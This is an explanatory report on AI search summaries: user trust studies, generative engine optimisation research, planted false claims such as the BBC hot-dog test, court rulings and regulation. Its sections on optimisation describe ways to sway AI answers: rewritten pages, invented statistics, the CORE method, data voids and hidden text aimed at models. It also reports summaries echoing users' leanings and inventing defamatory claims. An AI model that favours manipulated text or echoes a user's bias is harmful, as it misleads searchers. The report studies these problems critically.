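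In the first of two experiments, 115 people researched universal health care, funding for sanctuary cities or student debt relief, then wrote a short essay. They used a conventional search engine, a conversational system based on a language model, or the same system with links to its sources. All three systems searched the same 47 documents, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and 9 were neutral. Participants had to make at least three queries.

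People using the conversational systems asked more one-sided questions than those using conventional search. Everyone searched the same balanced set of documents, so a biased collection can't explain the difference. One likely reason is that people who see a list of titles come across opposing views before they write their next query, while people who read a written answer mostly think of further questions about its content.

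The second experiment, with 213 people, gave the language model an opinion. When that opinion matched the user's, the user's questions became more biased. This can matter even if a search engine's makers don't deliberately give a model an opinion, because a model can also pick up a leaning from its training data or from the wording of the question. Aral and colleagues mention a search for "beneficial effects of nicotine", for which Google's AI summary listed better mood and concentration, and less appetite and muscle tension. The summary answered the question as asked, and it would have encouraged a person hoping to justify smoking.

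Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment rated answers to political questions 0.31 points higher than answers to other questions. After reading the questions, the researchers suggest that people had often worded them to fit what they already believed. This may explain the higher ratings, but the researchers didn't measure whether the answers matched each person's opinions.

The result by Sharma and colleagues applies most directly to AI Mode and chat assistants, where people ask follow-up questions. It applies less directly to someone who types one query and reads an AI Overview above a list of links, though that difference is shrinking as Google merges AI Overviews and AI Mode. The participants also did not choose their topics. People with a personal interest in a controversy might ask even more one-sided questions, or might already know the other side and look for it.

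### What satisfaction ratings miss

Search companies ask users whether they are satisfied. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, November 2026) provides data for checking whether satisfied users are also well informed. Some of the researchers work at Baidu. They used 6,589 searches from an unnamed commercial search engine, where a short questionnaire under the AI summary asked users to rate it from 1 to 5. They also had 31 people do search tasks in a laboratory and rate 554 summaries in the same way.

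The researchers then scored the summaries with several automatic tools. Some measure groundedness, meaning whether the sources support the text, and others measure answer relevance, meaning whether the text addresses the question. The researchers calculated how closely these scores correlated with the users' ratings.

| Automatic score | Correlation with satisfaction, real searches | Correlation with satisfaction, laboratory |
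|---|---|---|
| Groundedness (TruLens) | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Faithfulness to the sources (RAGAs) | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Answer relevance (TruLens) | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Answer relevance (RAGAs) | 0.23 | 0.12 |

In real searches, users were almost as likely to be satisfied with a poorly grounded summary as with a well grounded one. Based on squared correlations, the best relevance score accounted for about 10% of the variation in satisfaction, and groundedness for about 0.1%. Users can tell whether a summary addresses their question, but they can't tell whether its claims are in the sources unless they open the sources.

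The automatic scores are imperfect, so they could hide part of a real relationship between groundedness and satisfaction. If nearly all the summaries were well grounded, users would also have had little variation to respond to. But the relevance scores come from the same kind of tools and still correlate somewhat with satisfaction. The 31 people in the laboratory showed slightly higher correlations for groundedness, perhaps because they had more time.

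The questionnaire also asked for reasons, and satisfied users could choose "Trustworthy", which records an impression. Such an impression may be based on little reading. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), 30 people tried a search engine for academic literature with and without AI summaries. The 25 who rated the summaries' reliability gave an average score of 4.8 out of 7, yet participants rarely expanded the summaries, which showed only the first four lines by default. Half of the participants preferred the version with summaries, eight preferred the one without, and the rest had no preference.

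Users' actions on the page are also hard to interpret. In ordinary search, staying on a clicked page for more than 30 seconds usually counts as a good sign. Wang, Shi and colleagues note that after an AI summary, it may mean that the summary made the reader curious or left the question unanswered. Their method, in which a language model interprets each action in context, raised the correlation with satisfaction in real searches to 0.46.

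They suggest using predicted satisfaction as a reward for training AI summaries. This would encourage summaries that people like, but on these figures it would barely encourage summaries that stay close to their sources, unless the engine rewarded that separately. The unchanged ratings in Agarwal and Sen's field experiment have the same limit, because people may be equally satisfied with and without summaries but better informed in one case than the other.

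### Laboratory tasks and ordinary searches

Apart from the satisfaction ratings in the search logs, all of these results come from people doing tasks that researchers assigned. Li and Aral's participants had to rate nine answers they hadn't asked for, and those who looked at the pages about raw milk never typed a query. In ordinary searches, many people skip the summary or glance at its first line, so the small effects of links and labels on trust might be even smaller. But those effects could also add up over thousands of searches, which an experiment lasting a few minutes can't show.

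The over-reliance that Spatharioti and colleagues found probably carries over to daily use. People in the laboratory knew their choices were being recorded, which should have made them more careful than usual, yet most asked only one question. In daily use, few people open any cited source. Unlike the laboratory tool, AI Overviews appear above ordinary results, which sometimes expose a mistake.

Li and Aral, like Ding and colleagues, collected their ratings in early 2024, before most Americans had seen an AI Overview and before the advice to put glue on pizza became widely known. Average trust may have risen or fallen since. In Li and Aral's data, frequent users of generative search trusted its answers more, which suggests that trust could have grown with use, though people who trusted AI from the start may also have used it more. Newer models do not make it easier to judge a link without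 opening it, so the studies' age matters less for that conclusion.

Li and Aral write that only search engine companies can run design experiments on real searches, and that they are unlikely to publish the results. Agarwal and Sen have since shown that outsiders can run them with a browser extension. A similar extension could remove the links from some users' summaries, or colour the claims that the cited pages don't support. Researchers could then measure how often people check the claims, and whether they still remember wrong answers a week later.

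## Pages written to influence the summary

Few readers open the pages a summary draws on, so the people who write those pages can influence the summary without readers noticing who they are.

A company that praises its own accounting software competes with nine other entries in a list of ten links. When a model summarizes those pages, the company's praise may become part of the only text that people read.

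One page can outweigh several others this way. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues searched Google for who had won a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua that was due to take place that night. The AI Overview named Paul. It cited several pages, but only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account claimed that he had won. The other pages presumably named no winner, so that post was the only text that answered the question. Wan and colleagues found a similar tendency in an experiment covered in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*. When pages conflicted, models favoured text that addressed the question directly, often over text with signs of credibility such as scientific references.

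An author has the most influence on a summary when few pages cover its subject. A false claim about aspirin competes with thousands of accurate pages, but one about a tiny company may have no competition. Researchers call such gaps data voids. Query fan-out may lead an engine to more of them, because the extra searches can be narrower than what the user typed.

### Generative engine optimisation

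Businesses have long adapted their pages to rank higher in search results, a practice called search engine optimisation. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means changing web content so that generative search engines use or cite it more. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues introduced the term in *GEO* (2023) and ran the first systematic test. *GEO* was presented at KDD, a data-mining conference, in 2024.

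The researchers built their own engine, which took the text of Google's top five results for a query and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write an answer with citations. For each of 1,000 test queries, they picked one of the five pages at random and had a language model rewrite it in nine ways. They compared the engine's answers before and after each rewrite.

Their main measure is a page's share of the answer, based on the length of the sentences that cite it. Earlier sentences count more:

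weight of a sentence = number of words × e^(−k/N)

Here k is the sentence's position and N is the number of sentences. The five pages' shares add up to 100%. If an answer has two equally long sentences that each cite a different page, the first page gets 62% and the second 38%.

| Change to the page | Share of the answer | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | |
| Added quotations | 27.2% | +41% |
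| Added statistics | 25.2% | +31% |
| More fluent wording | 24.7% | +28% |
| Added references to sources | 24.6% | +27% |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3% | +10% |
| Repeated keywords from the query | 17.7% | −8% |

The widely repeated claim that generative engine optimization (GEO) raises visibility by up to 40% is based on the top result. In a smaller test on Perplexity, adding quotations raised the share from 24.1% to 29.1%.

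These figures apply only to pages the model has already received, so they don't show whether a search engine would find the rewritten page or whether more people would visit it. The language model that rewrote the pages also didn't have to keep to the facts. For example, it added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade" to a page about robots at work. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of better evidence from the effect of text that only looks better supported.

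A page that gains visibility in a summary takes it from other pages. When Aggarwal and colleagues added references to all five pages at once, the page ranked fifth on Google gained 115% in visibility and the top page lost 30%. They see this as an opportunity for small websites, but dishonest small websites would benefit just as much.

### Gains outside the original test

Later experiments found much smaller benefits. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* reviews work by Puerto and colleagues, who tested rewriting methods in six subject areas. Only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a statistically significant gain, not many more than chance would produce. Moving a page higher in the model's input had a larger effect than most rewrites. Kim and colleagues used a system that had to find pages among 171,003 documents before writing. Rewriting a page's body text made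 it about 9% less likely to reach the top twenty and cut its citations by 6%.

Grossman and colleagues doubt GEO for a different reason. The sources of AI Overviews change between identical searches and overlap little with Gemini's, so they conclude that optimising for a high position "may be unreliable". This is a good reason to distrust a consultant who rewrites a page, sees it cited and claims the credit, but it is weaker evidence that rewriting has no effect. If a change raised a page's chance of being cited from 20% to 30%, the page would still get about 50% more citations over thousands of searches. The low overlap between engines is a bigger obstacle, because a change that works on one may fail on another.

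*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested rewritten pages on several engines. The researchers invented 80 brands and published six product pages for each, with the same specifications and nearly the same price on all six. One page kept its plain original text, and each of the others had its description and customer reviews rewritten with a different GEO method. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini the six web addresses and asked for a ranking. They also gave the text directly to several models without web access, including Claude.

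| Version ranked first | ChatGPT | Grok | Gemini | Claude, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 2.5% | 0% | 10.0% | 44.9% |
| Added statistics | 10.0% | 11.3% | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| CORE | 76.3% | 67.5% | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Three other methods together | 11.3% | 21.3% | 18.8% | 51.3% |

CORE, a method that repeatedly revises a text according to how models rank it, performed best on all three engines, so some gains carry over from one engine to another. For individual brands, however, any two engines agreed on the best product only 49% to 66% of the time.

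The test favoured CORE on ChatGPT, because the researchers had used ChatGPT's own rankings to improve the texts that ranked poorly. They also supplied the pages' addresses, so the results are little evidence of whether an engine would find the pages by itself. An honest shop also couldn't use any technique that requires rewriting its customers' reviews.

The Gemini result was unstable as well. With equal prices and the links in random order, CORE came first for 82.5% of brands. The figure was 23.8% when its link was always last and 28.8% when it was always first. Link order alone can hardly explain both large drops, so something else probably changed between the runs.

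There is even less evidence that GEO brings visitors. Watanabe and Nakayashiki studied a website whose owners had optimised some of its pages. Visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold, but visits to the untouched pages rose 3.5-fold over the same period. They estimated that the changes increased visits by a further factor of 1.8, but in one of their checks this effect was indistinguishable from chance.

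### Invented claims on ordinary pages

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested whether AI search would repeat a falsehood by publishing an article on a little-visited personal website about the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists. The article cited an invented contest in South Dakota and named Germain as the winner. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating this to anyone who asked, according to Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. AI search also repeated a second article, about made-up traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When the host of the Scientific American interview searched for the subject during the recording, the AI Overview described the officers as real.

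Google and OpenAI told Germain that they already knew about the problem and were working on it.

The test shows that these engines can repeat a claim from a single page when nothing contradicts it. It doesn't show how often they repeat false claims on subjects that many people write about. A later attempt suggests that planting a claim is harder when other pages already cover the subject. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article claiming the hot-dog title, but the AI system still named Germain. By then the BBC and several blogs had repeated Germain's claim, which Germain thinks was probably the main reason. The BBC article had called the claim false, so a correction may have helped the claim persist.

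Germain also found serious cases, including an answer about a medical product that drew on a fake study published by a company. In controlled tests from 2025, Nestaas and colleagues found that text designed to sway a model raised the share of answers recommending a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%, though the AI products they tested have changed since.

People can spread a chatbot's false claims further. Researchers put out information about an invented disease, including fake papers, and chatbots presented the disease as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India then cited the papers as genuine in the medical journal *Cureus*, which later retracted their article. A chatbot may repeat a false claim from a page it fetched or from its training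 data. A search engine can drop a page from its index fairly quickly, but a claim learned in training may persist until the company updates the model.

### Self-serving lists and machine-written pages

Companies also publish lists of the "best" products in their field and put themselves first. Germain told Scientific American about a study, which he didn't name, in which ChatGPT cited such a list in roughly 44% of searches for the best product of some kind. The share of all cited pages that are such lists could be much smaller. If each answer cites 15 pages, the lists need to make up only about 4% of citations for 44% of answers to include at least one. With four pages per answer, they would need to make up about 13%. The figure also doesn't show how often ChatGPT recommended the company's product.

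About 16% of cited pages appear to be AI-generated, but the share varies widely between engines. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four engines and checked the cited pages with a detector called Pangram. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. These figures for individual engines are probably too low, because the totals appear to include cited pages that the researchers couldn't read.

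The overall figure is probably too low as well. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram on 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, and it missed 31% of them. If it missed the same proportion among the cited pages and never wrongly flagged a human text, the true share would be about 23%.

Most of these pages came from rarely cited sites. The 25 most cited sites, which include Wikipedia, received 24% of all citations but supplied 3% of the AI-written pages. Blocking a few large sites would therefore remove few of these pages. The study didn't assess whether the pages were accurate or why someone published them, so it doesn't measure manipulation.

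### Defences

Google's ordinary ranking systems choose the pages for its summaries, so the signals they use against spam also protect the summaries. Those signals help most when better pages exist. If only one page matches a search, it can rank first even if it is weak.

Google also has rules against spam. In 2024 it banned mass-producing unoriginal pages to manipulate rankings, whether people or software write them (Google, 2024). On 15 May 2026 it extended its definition of spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Gizmodo reported that the sentence defining spam had not mentioned AI before. The change followed the BBC's investigation, but Google told reporters that the change only clarified rules it already enforced (Ticong, 2026). PPC Land (2026) also found no new rules in it. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

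Nobody outside Google appears to have measured AI Overviews before and after the change, so its effect is unknown. The rule is also hard to apply, since all GEO tries to influence AI answers and some of it is ordinary good writing. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* proposes four tests for acceptable changes to a page: the facts stay true, the evidence is genuine, the page contains no hidden commands to the model, and the author discloses any commercial interest.

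Enforcement also varies by region. Some advertisers place pages on a respected site to benefit from its reputation. Google can penalise those pages in most of the world, but in the European Economic Area it can only rank them separately from the rest of the site.

A third defence is to show no summary, as Google does for most trending searches. Grossman and colleagues think this may be a deliberate safeguard. It doesn't cover every subject that few pages discuss, since the hula-hooping search produced a summary about people who don't exist.

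Researchers have also tried to make the models harder to manipulate. Zheng and colleagues compared the retrieved pages with one another before the model used them, which cut the success of some attacks by up to 80% with little loss of accuracy. This method presumably helps less when there are no other pages to compare. Nimase and colleagues found that simple filters caught most of the manipulative text they tested but missed some fluent rewrites. A stricter filter could penalise small firms that describe their products honestly.

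The choice of model may also matter. In the test by Kong and colleagues, Claude ranked the CORE pages last on average. However, it received the texts directly, and the researchers don't explain the result.

### Compared with older search spam

Many of the methods are old. Google's spam policy still lists keyword stuffing, white text on a white background, paid links and large sets of near-identical pages. Hidden text can now target the model that writes the answer as well as the software that ranks the page, but site owners hide it for the same reason.

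A spam page used to need a click and then had to convince the visitor, but now its claim can reach readers through a summary without their ever seeing the page. Lily Ray, who runs a search consultancy and gave Germain the tip behind the hot-dog test, calls this a "one true answer" world.

Experts told Germain that such basic tricks would not have fooled older search engines. That is only partly convincing for the hot-dog article, because an ordinary search would probably have listed it first too, as no other page covered the subject. But the searcher would have seen that the article's author was the champion it named, and could have judged the claim accordingly.

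The successful techniques have also become harder to recognise. In the test by Aggarwal and colleagues, repeating keywords lowered a page's share of the answer, while adding quotations and statistics raised it. Readers can easily see repeated keywords, but an invented statistic can make a page look better researched than an honest one. When Kong and colleagues used the statistics method on their 80 products, a checking program flagged unsupported numbers in every description, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". The program could compare each description with the product's specifications, which a search engine often won't have.

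## Opting out, corrections and legal responsibility

Searchers can avoid an AI summary for a single search by adding "-AI" to the query or opening the "Web" tab on the results page, as Grossman and colleagues note. The Web tab shows only links to pages, so it also removes the blocks of videos and images. A minus sign normally tells Google to leave out pages containing the word that follows, so "-AI" may hide useful pages when the search is about AI. Google has no setting that turns summaries off permanently, so people who want that have to install a browser extension or use another search engine. Some participants in Agarwal and Sen's experiment installed an extension to avoid AI Mode.

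Readers can also rate a summary with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The ratings go to Google, which doesn't publish how many lead to a change, and other searchers may keep seeing the same text. Aral and colleagues want regulators to make search companies publish the number of complaints on each topic.

### What website owners can switch off

Until June 2026 a site could not opt out of AI Overviews without also affecting how it appeared in ordinary search results. Blocking Google-Extended keeps a site's pages out of Gemini but not out of the summaries. Grossman and colleagues write that Google let sites leave AI Overviews only by leaving its search results entirely. A less drastic option was to forbid snippets, because Google summarises only pages from which it may show them, but this also removes the extract under the site's ordinary links.

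On 3 June 2026 Google began testing a separate switch in Search Console with some British site owners. By 31 August it had extended the switch to all websites worldwide, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026).

| What the owner does | What it stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks Google-Extended | training of Gemini models on the site, and its use in Gemini's answers | AI Overviews, AI Mode and ordinary results |
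| Chooses "exclude" in Search Console | links to the site and use of its text in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features of Discover, Google's news feed | ordinary results and AI training |
| Forbids snippets | use in summaries, and the extract under ordinary links | the ordinary link |
| Adds a "noindex" instruction | any appearance in Google Search | nothing in Google Search |

Every site is included by default. After an owner chooses "exclude", Google generally removes the content within one or two days, though some of it can take longer. A newspaper could probably exclude its recipes and keep its news in by registering the recipe section separately, but it can't yet apply the setting to single articles. Google's help page describes how a separately registered section inherits the site's setting, and PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* (2026) reports that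 the section's owner can override it. The same article describes the switch as working only for a whole domain, which seems too strict.

AI Overviews sometimes contain a "Top Stories" block, which also exists in ordinary search. Search Engine Journal reports that the founder of NewzDash thinks news sites that opt out will probably disappear from that block too, but Google has not confirmed this.

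#### The price of leaving

Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* argues for staying in its AI features, saying that they help people find websites and that "people are more satisfied with Search, and they are searching more often". Agarwal and Sen's experiment found no clear sign of either effect. Google promises not to use the opt-out switch as a ranking signal elsewhere in Search, but warns that sites that opt out will get no traffic from the AI features.

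The warning about traffic is fair, and a site that opts out on its own probably gains little. Google can still write the summary from other sites, whose content may be similar. The excluded site keeps its ordinary link, but it gives up its link inside the summary and still loses clicks to the summary. Site owners could hope to win those clicks back only if so many of them opted out that Google had too little to summarise.

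Opting out is therefore most useful as a threat in negotiations over payment. Tobitt (2026) reports in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out of Google* that new deals with Google prevent some publishers from opting out. Critics also object that sites are included by default. PPC Land points out that site owners have to notice the switch, understand what it doesn't cover and act, which is hardest for small sites with no one to follow Google's announcements.

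### British rules and a European investigation

The switch arrived on the same day as an order from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition regulator. In October 2025 the CMA had given Google "strategic market status" in search, a legal label for entrenched market power. The CMA can set rules for a company with this status without first finding that it broke the law.

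The CMA's order, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), goes further than the switch. Google must let publishers withhold their pages from AI training, grounding and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on selected material). The CMA added fine-tuning after publishers argued that Google could otherwise use it to get around an opt-out from grounding. The rules cover Google's other AI services as well as Search, and forbid Google from ranking or displaying a site differently in ordinary results because it opted out.

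According to the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must also explain how its AI uses publishers' content, give publishers detailed figures on how users engage with it, and take reasonable steps to attribute it clearly and accurately.

Google and publishers disagreed about how hard an opt-out would be to build. In February 2026 a senior Google executive said that a clean opt-out from AI Overviews would be a huge engineering project. Two publishers told the CMA that a tag in a page's code, like those Google already reads for other purposes, would be enough to exclude single pages. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* (2026) reports that Google accepted that page-level control was feasible but said it needed nine months. The CMA thought the burden was unlikely to be high, because Google had announced in March that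 it was already working on new controls.

In its press release, the CMA (2026) gives Google nine months, until early March 2027, to make all the changes. PPC Land reports that the main legal obligations start on 3 December 2026 and that page-level controls arrive on 3 March 2027. Google also has to publish a compliance report every six months in the first year. There is little evidence yet of how well the rules work.

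Several publishers asked the CMA for separate opt-outs from AI Overviews and AI Mode, because a site may feel that AI Overviews are too prominent to leave but still want to leave AI Mode. The CMA saw no convincing case "at this stage" for finer controls, or for a special complaints procedure about attribution. The lack of a complaints procedure matters because audits keep finding claims that the cited pages don't contain. A newspaper cited for something it never published has to raise this with Google, or tell the CMA and hope that it acts on the general duty.

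In December 2025 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened an investigation into how Google's AI features use content from publishers and other creators. The Independent Publishers Alliance had complained to the Commission in June 2025 about lost traffic and revenue. Such investigations have no legal deadline, and PPC Land's mid-2026 account gives no outcome. In July 2026 PPC Land reported that the Commission was preparing a fine under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large online platforms, partly over concerns that AI Overviews favour Google's own services.

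### The Munich ruling

None of these rules helps a person or company that a summary describes falsely. A German court ruled on such a case on 28 May 2026. The press reported it in June, and *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) dates the ruling to 12 June.

Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026) describes a case brought by a publishing house that runs the online shop Verlagshaus24 and by its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. In January 2026, searches for the shop's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced AI Overviews that began with "Yes". The summaries described the shop as known for dubious practices, claimed that it lured customers into subscriptions, and connected it with other firms. The first source they cited was a law firm's warning that didn't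 mention the plaintiffs.

The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't handle complaints sent to that address and pointed to an online form, which the lawyers then used. On 10 February a search still produced a similar summary. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

#### Why a summary differs from a link

Google argued that it only displayed other people's information, and that German law therefore protected it as it protects an ordinary search engine. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled in 2018 that a search engine doesn't have to check the pages it links to and must act only once someone has pointed out an obvious violation. The court reasoned that a search engine normally has no contact with the people who write those pages, and that people couldn't find their way around the web without search engines.

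The Munich judges decided that these reasons don't apply to AI Overviews. The summary answered the question in its own words and under its own headings, such as "What You Can Do". Above all, it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google could have checked it against the sources without contacting anyone. People can also manage without summaries, because the list of links already makes the web usable.

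The court also found that the publishers could not sue the linked websites, because those sites had never accused them of anything. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, it reasoned, a company harmed by a falsehood that takes some work to disprove would have nobody to hold responsible.

Google also argued that informed users know they should check the links. The court answered with a press-law rule about people who read only the front page, under which a newspaper is responsible for a front-page statement that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The judges said the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link, so Google's argument about convenience worked against it. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but says the theory of liability is not.

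The ruling applies most clearly to claims that the model made up. If a summary accurately repeats a false accusation from a website, the claim is not new and the victim can sue the website. The only remaining arguments for holding Google responsible would be that the summary uses its own wording, that Google can check it, and that it is dispensable. Checking it against its sources would also reveal no mismatch. The court did not decide whether Google's duty to review a summary begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained through two channels.

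#### Opinions and proof

The claim that the shop was "known for dubious business practices" counted as an opinion, which German law protects even when it is unfair. It lost that protection because it relied on the false connection with other firms, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026). The court also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and no person held it. The judges still weighed Google's interest against the publishers', so Security Management (2026) overstates the ruling when it reports that AI statements have no free speech protection.

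Google had to prove that the damaging factual claims were true, and it failed. It pointed to bad reviews of the shop, but these were about service and order handling.

Two of the publishers' requests failed. The court did not consider an alleged link to a debt collector damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google. It also found that neither summary claimed that the publishers sell subscriptions and collect payments unethically. This second finding is a little surprising, because the first summary, which the German text of the judgment (LG München I (2026)) reproduces, ends by warning of a known "scheme" that does almost exactly this. The judges apparently took those words to describe the scheme and not the company.

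#### Remedy and appeal

The order bars Google from repeating the claims. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or, in the extreme case, detention of its managers. As a preliminary injunction, the order awards no damages, but it was issued about four months after the first false summary. It also applies beyond Germany, because other EU countries recognise such decisions.

Security Management reports that Google will appeal, although it quotes Google as saying only that the company is "carefully reviewing this decision, which is not yet final". In The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google repeats that the summaries should "reflect" information already on the web, but the Munich summary did not do so, at least in its claim about the connected firms.

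In an earlier German case, decided in September 2025, the Frankfurt Regional Court instead dismissed a surgeon's complaint because the AI Overview turned out not to be false, though it accepted that a false one could in principle break the law. Individuals, unlike companies, may also be able to rely on the EU's data protection law, which includes a right to have personal data erased. The Munich court ruled out that law only because the plaintiffs were not natural persons.

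### Cases in the United States

Whose statement a summary is also matters in American law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides. If a court treats a summary as Google's own text, as the Munich judges did, that protection does not apply.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that allegedly made up a lawsuit against the company by the state's attorney general. The company wants compensation for lost business, which the German publishers could not get from an injunction. It also faces a harder task in court, because American plaintiffs usually have to prove that the defendant was at fault, and often that the statement was false. The Munich court made Google prove that its damaging claims were true.

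Warnings to users may also count for more. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a case where ChatGPT told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. One reason was that ChatGPT warns users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. That defence is weaker for AI Overviews, because Google puts its general disclaimer where many readers won't see it.

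### Corrections and proposed designs

Google's documented corrections mostly respond to single cases or embarrassing publicity. It limited the use of satire and forum posts after the advice about glue on pizza, and withdrew some liver test summaries after The Guardian's report. In the Munich case, later summaries warned searchers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm of a similar kind. Google told the court that a machine learning revision had removed the old text. The judges were not reassured, because the same algorithms could produce it again. That worry is realistic, given how often the answer to a repeated question changes. People who had read the January version had no way of knowing that Google had since replaced it.

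Aral and colleagues propose several changes to all summaries. The first is claim-level citation, in which each nontrivial claim links to the exact passage behind it. AI Overviews already link many sentences to passages that don't fully support them, so more links would help only if the search engine also checked that the passages support the claims. Unchecked links might even raise trust in false claims. Aral and colleagues list claim-level citation among the features that scientists should test in randomised experiments.

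They also recommend highlighting doubtful claims and putting badges on contested ones, and write that such signals "have been shown" to reduce over-reliance. This has been shown only for highlighting. The experiment they cite, by Spatharioti and colleagues, did not test badges for disagreement between sources, and its result for colours may not apply to them.

Nobody seems to have tested diversity targets, which would require summaries to draw on a wider range of reliable sites. Grossman and colleagues instead recommend that search companies rely more on popular and reputable sites, as ordinary search does. The two proposals are partly compatible, because both depend on knowing which small sites are reliable. Grossman and colleagues note that outside raters are less likely to have vetted small sites, and suggest that search companies pay for independent evaluations. Those evaluations would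 have to come before any diversity target.

For public health, civic information and emergencies, Aral and colleagues want a minimum number of varied source links that readers can see without scrolling. They also advise people to open at least two sources before acting on an answer about health, money or law. Both ideas are untested, and the first may change little if people keep clicking cited sources as rarely as they do now.

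Their proposal for regulators is easier to carry out. Large search companies would publish audited figures, by country and topic, on how often summaries appear, how often people click the sources and how many claims lack support. The CMA's order covers a small part of this by entitling publishers to figures on their own pages, but it does not require Google to publish how often its summaries are wrong.
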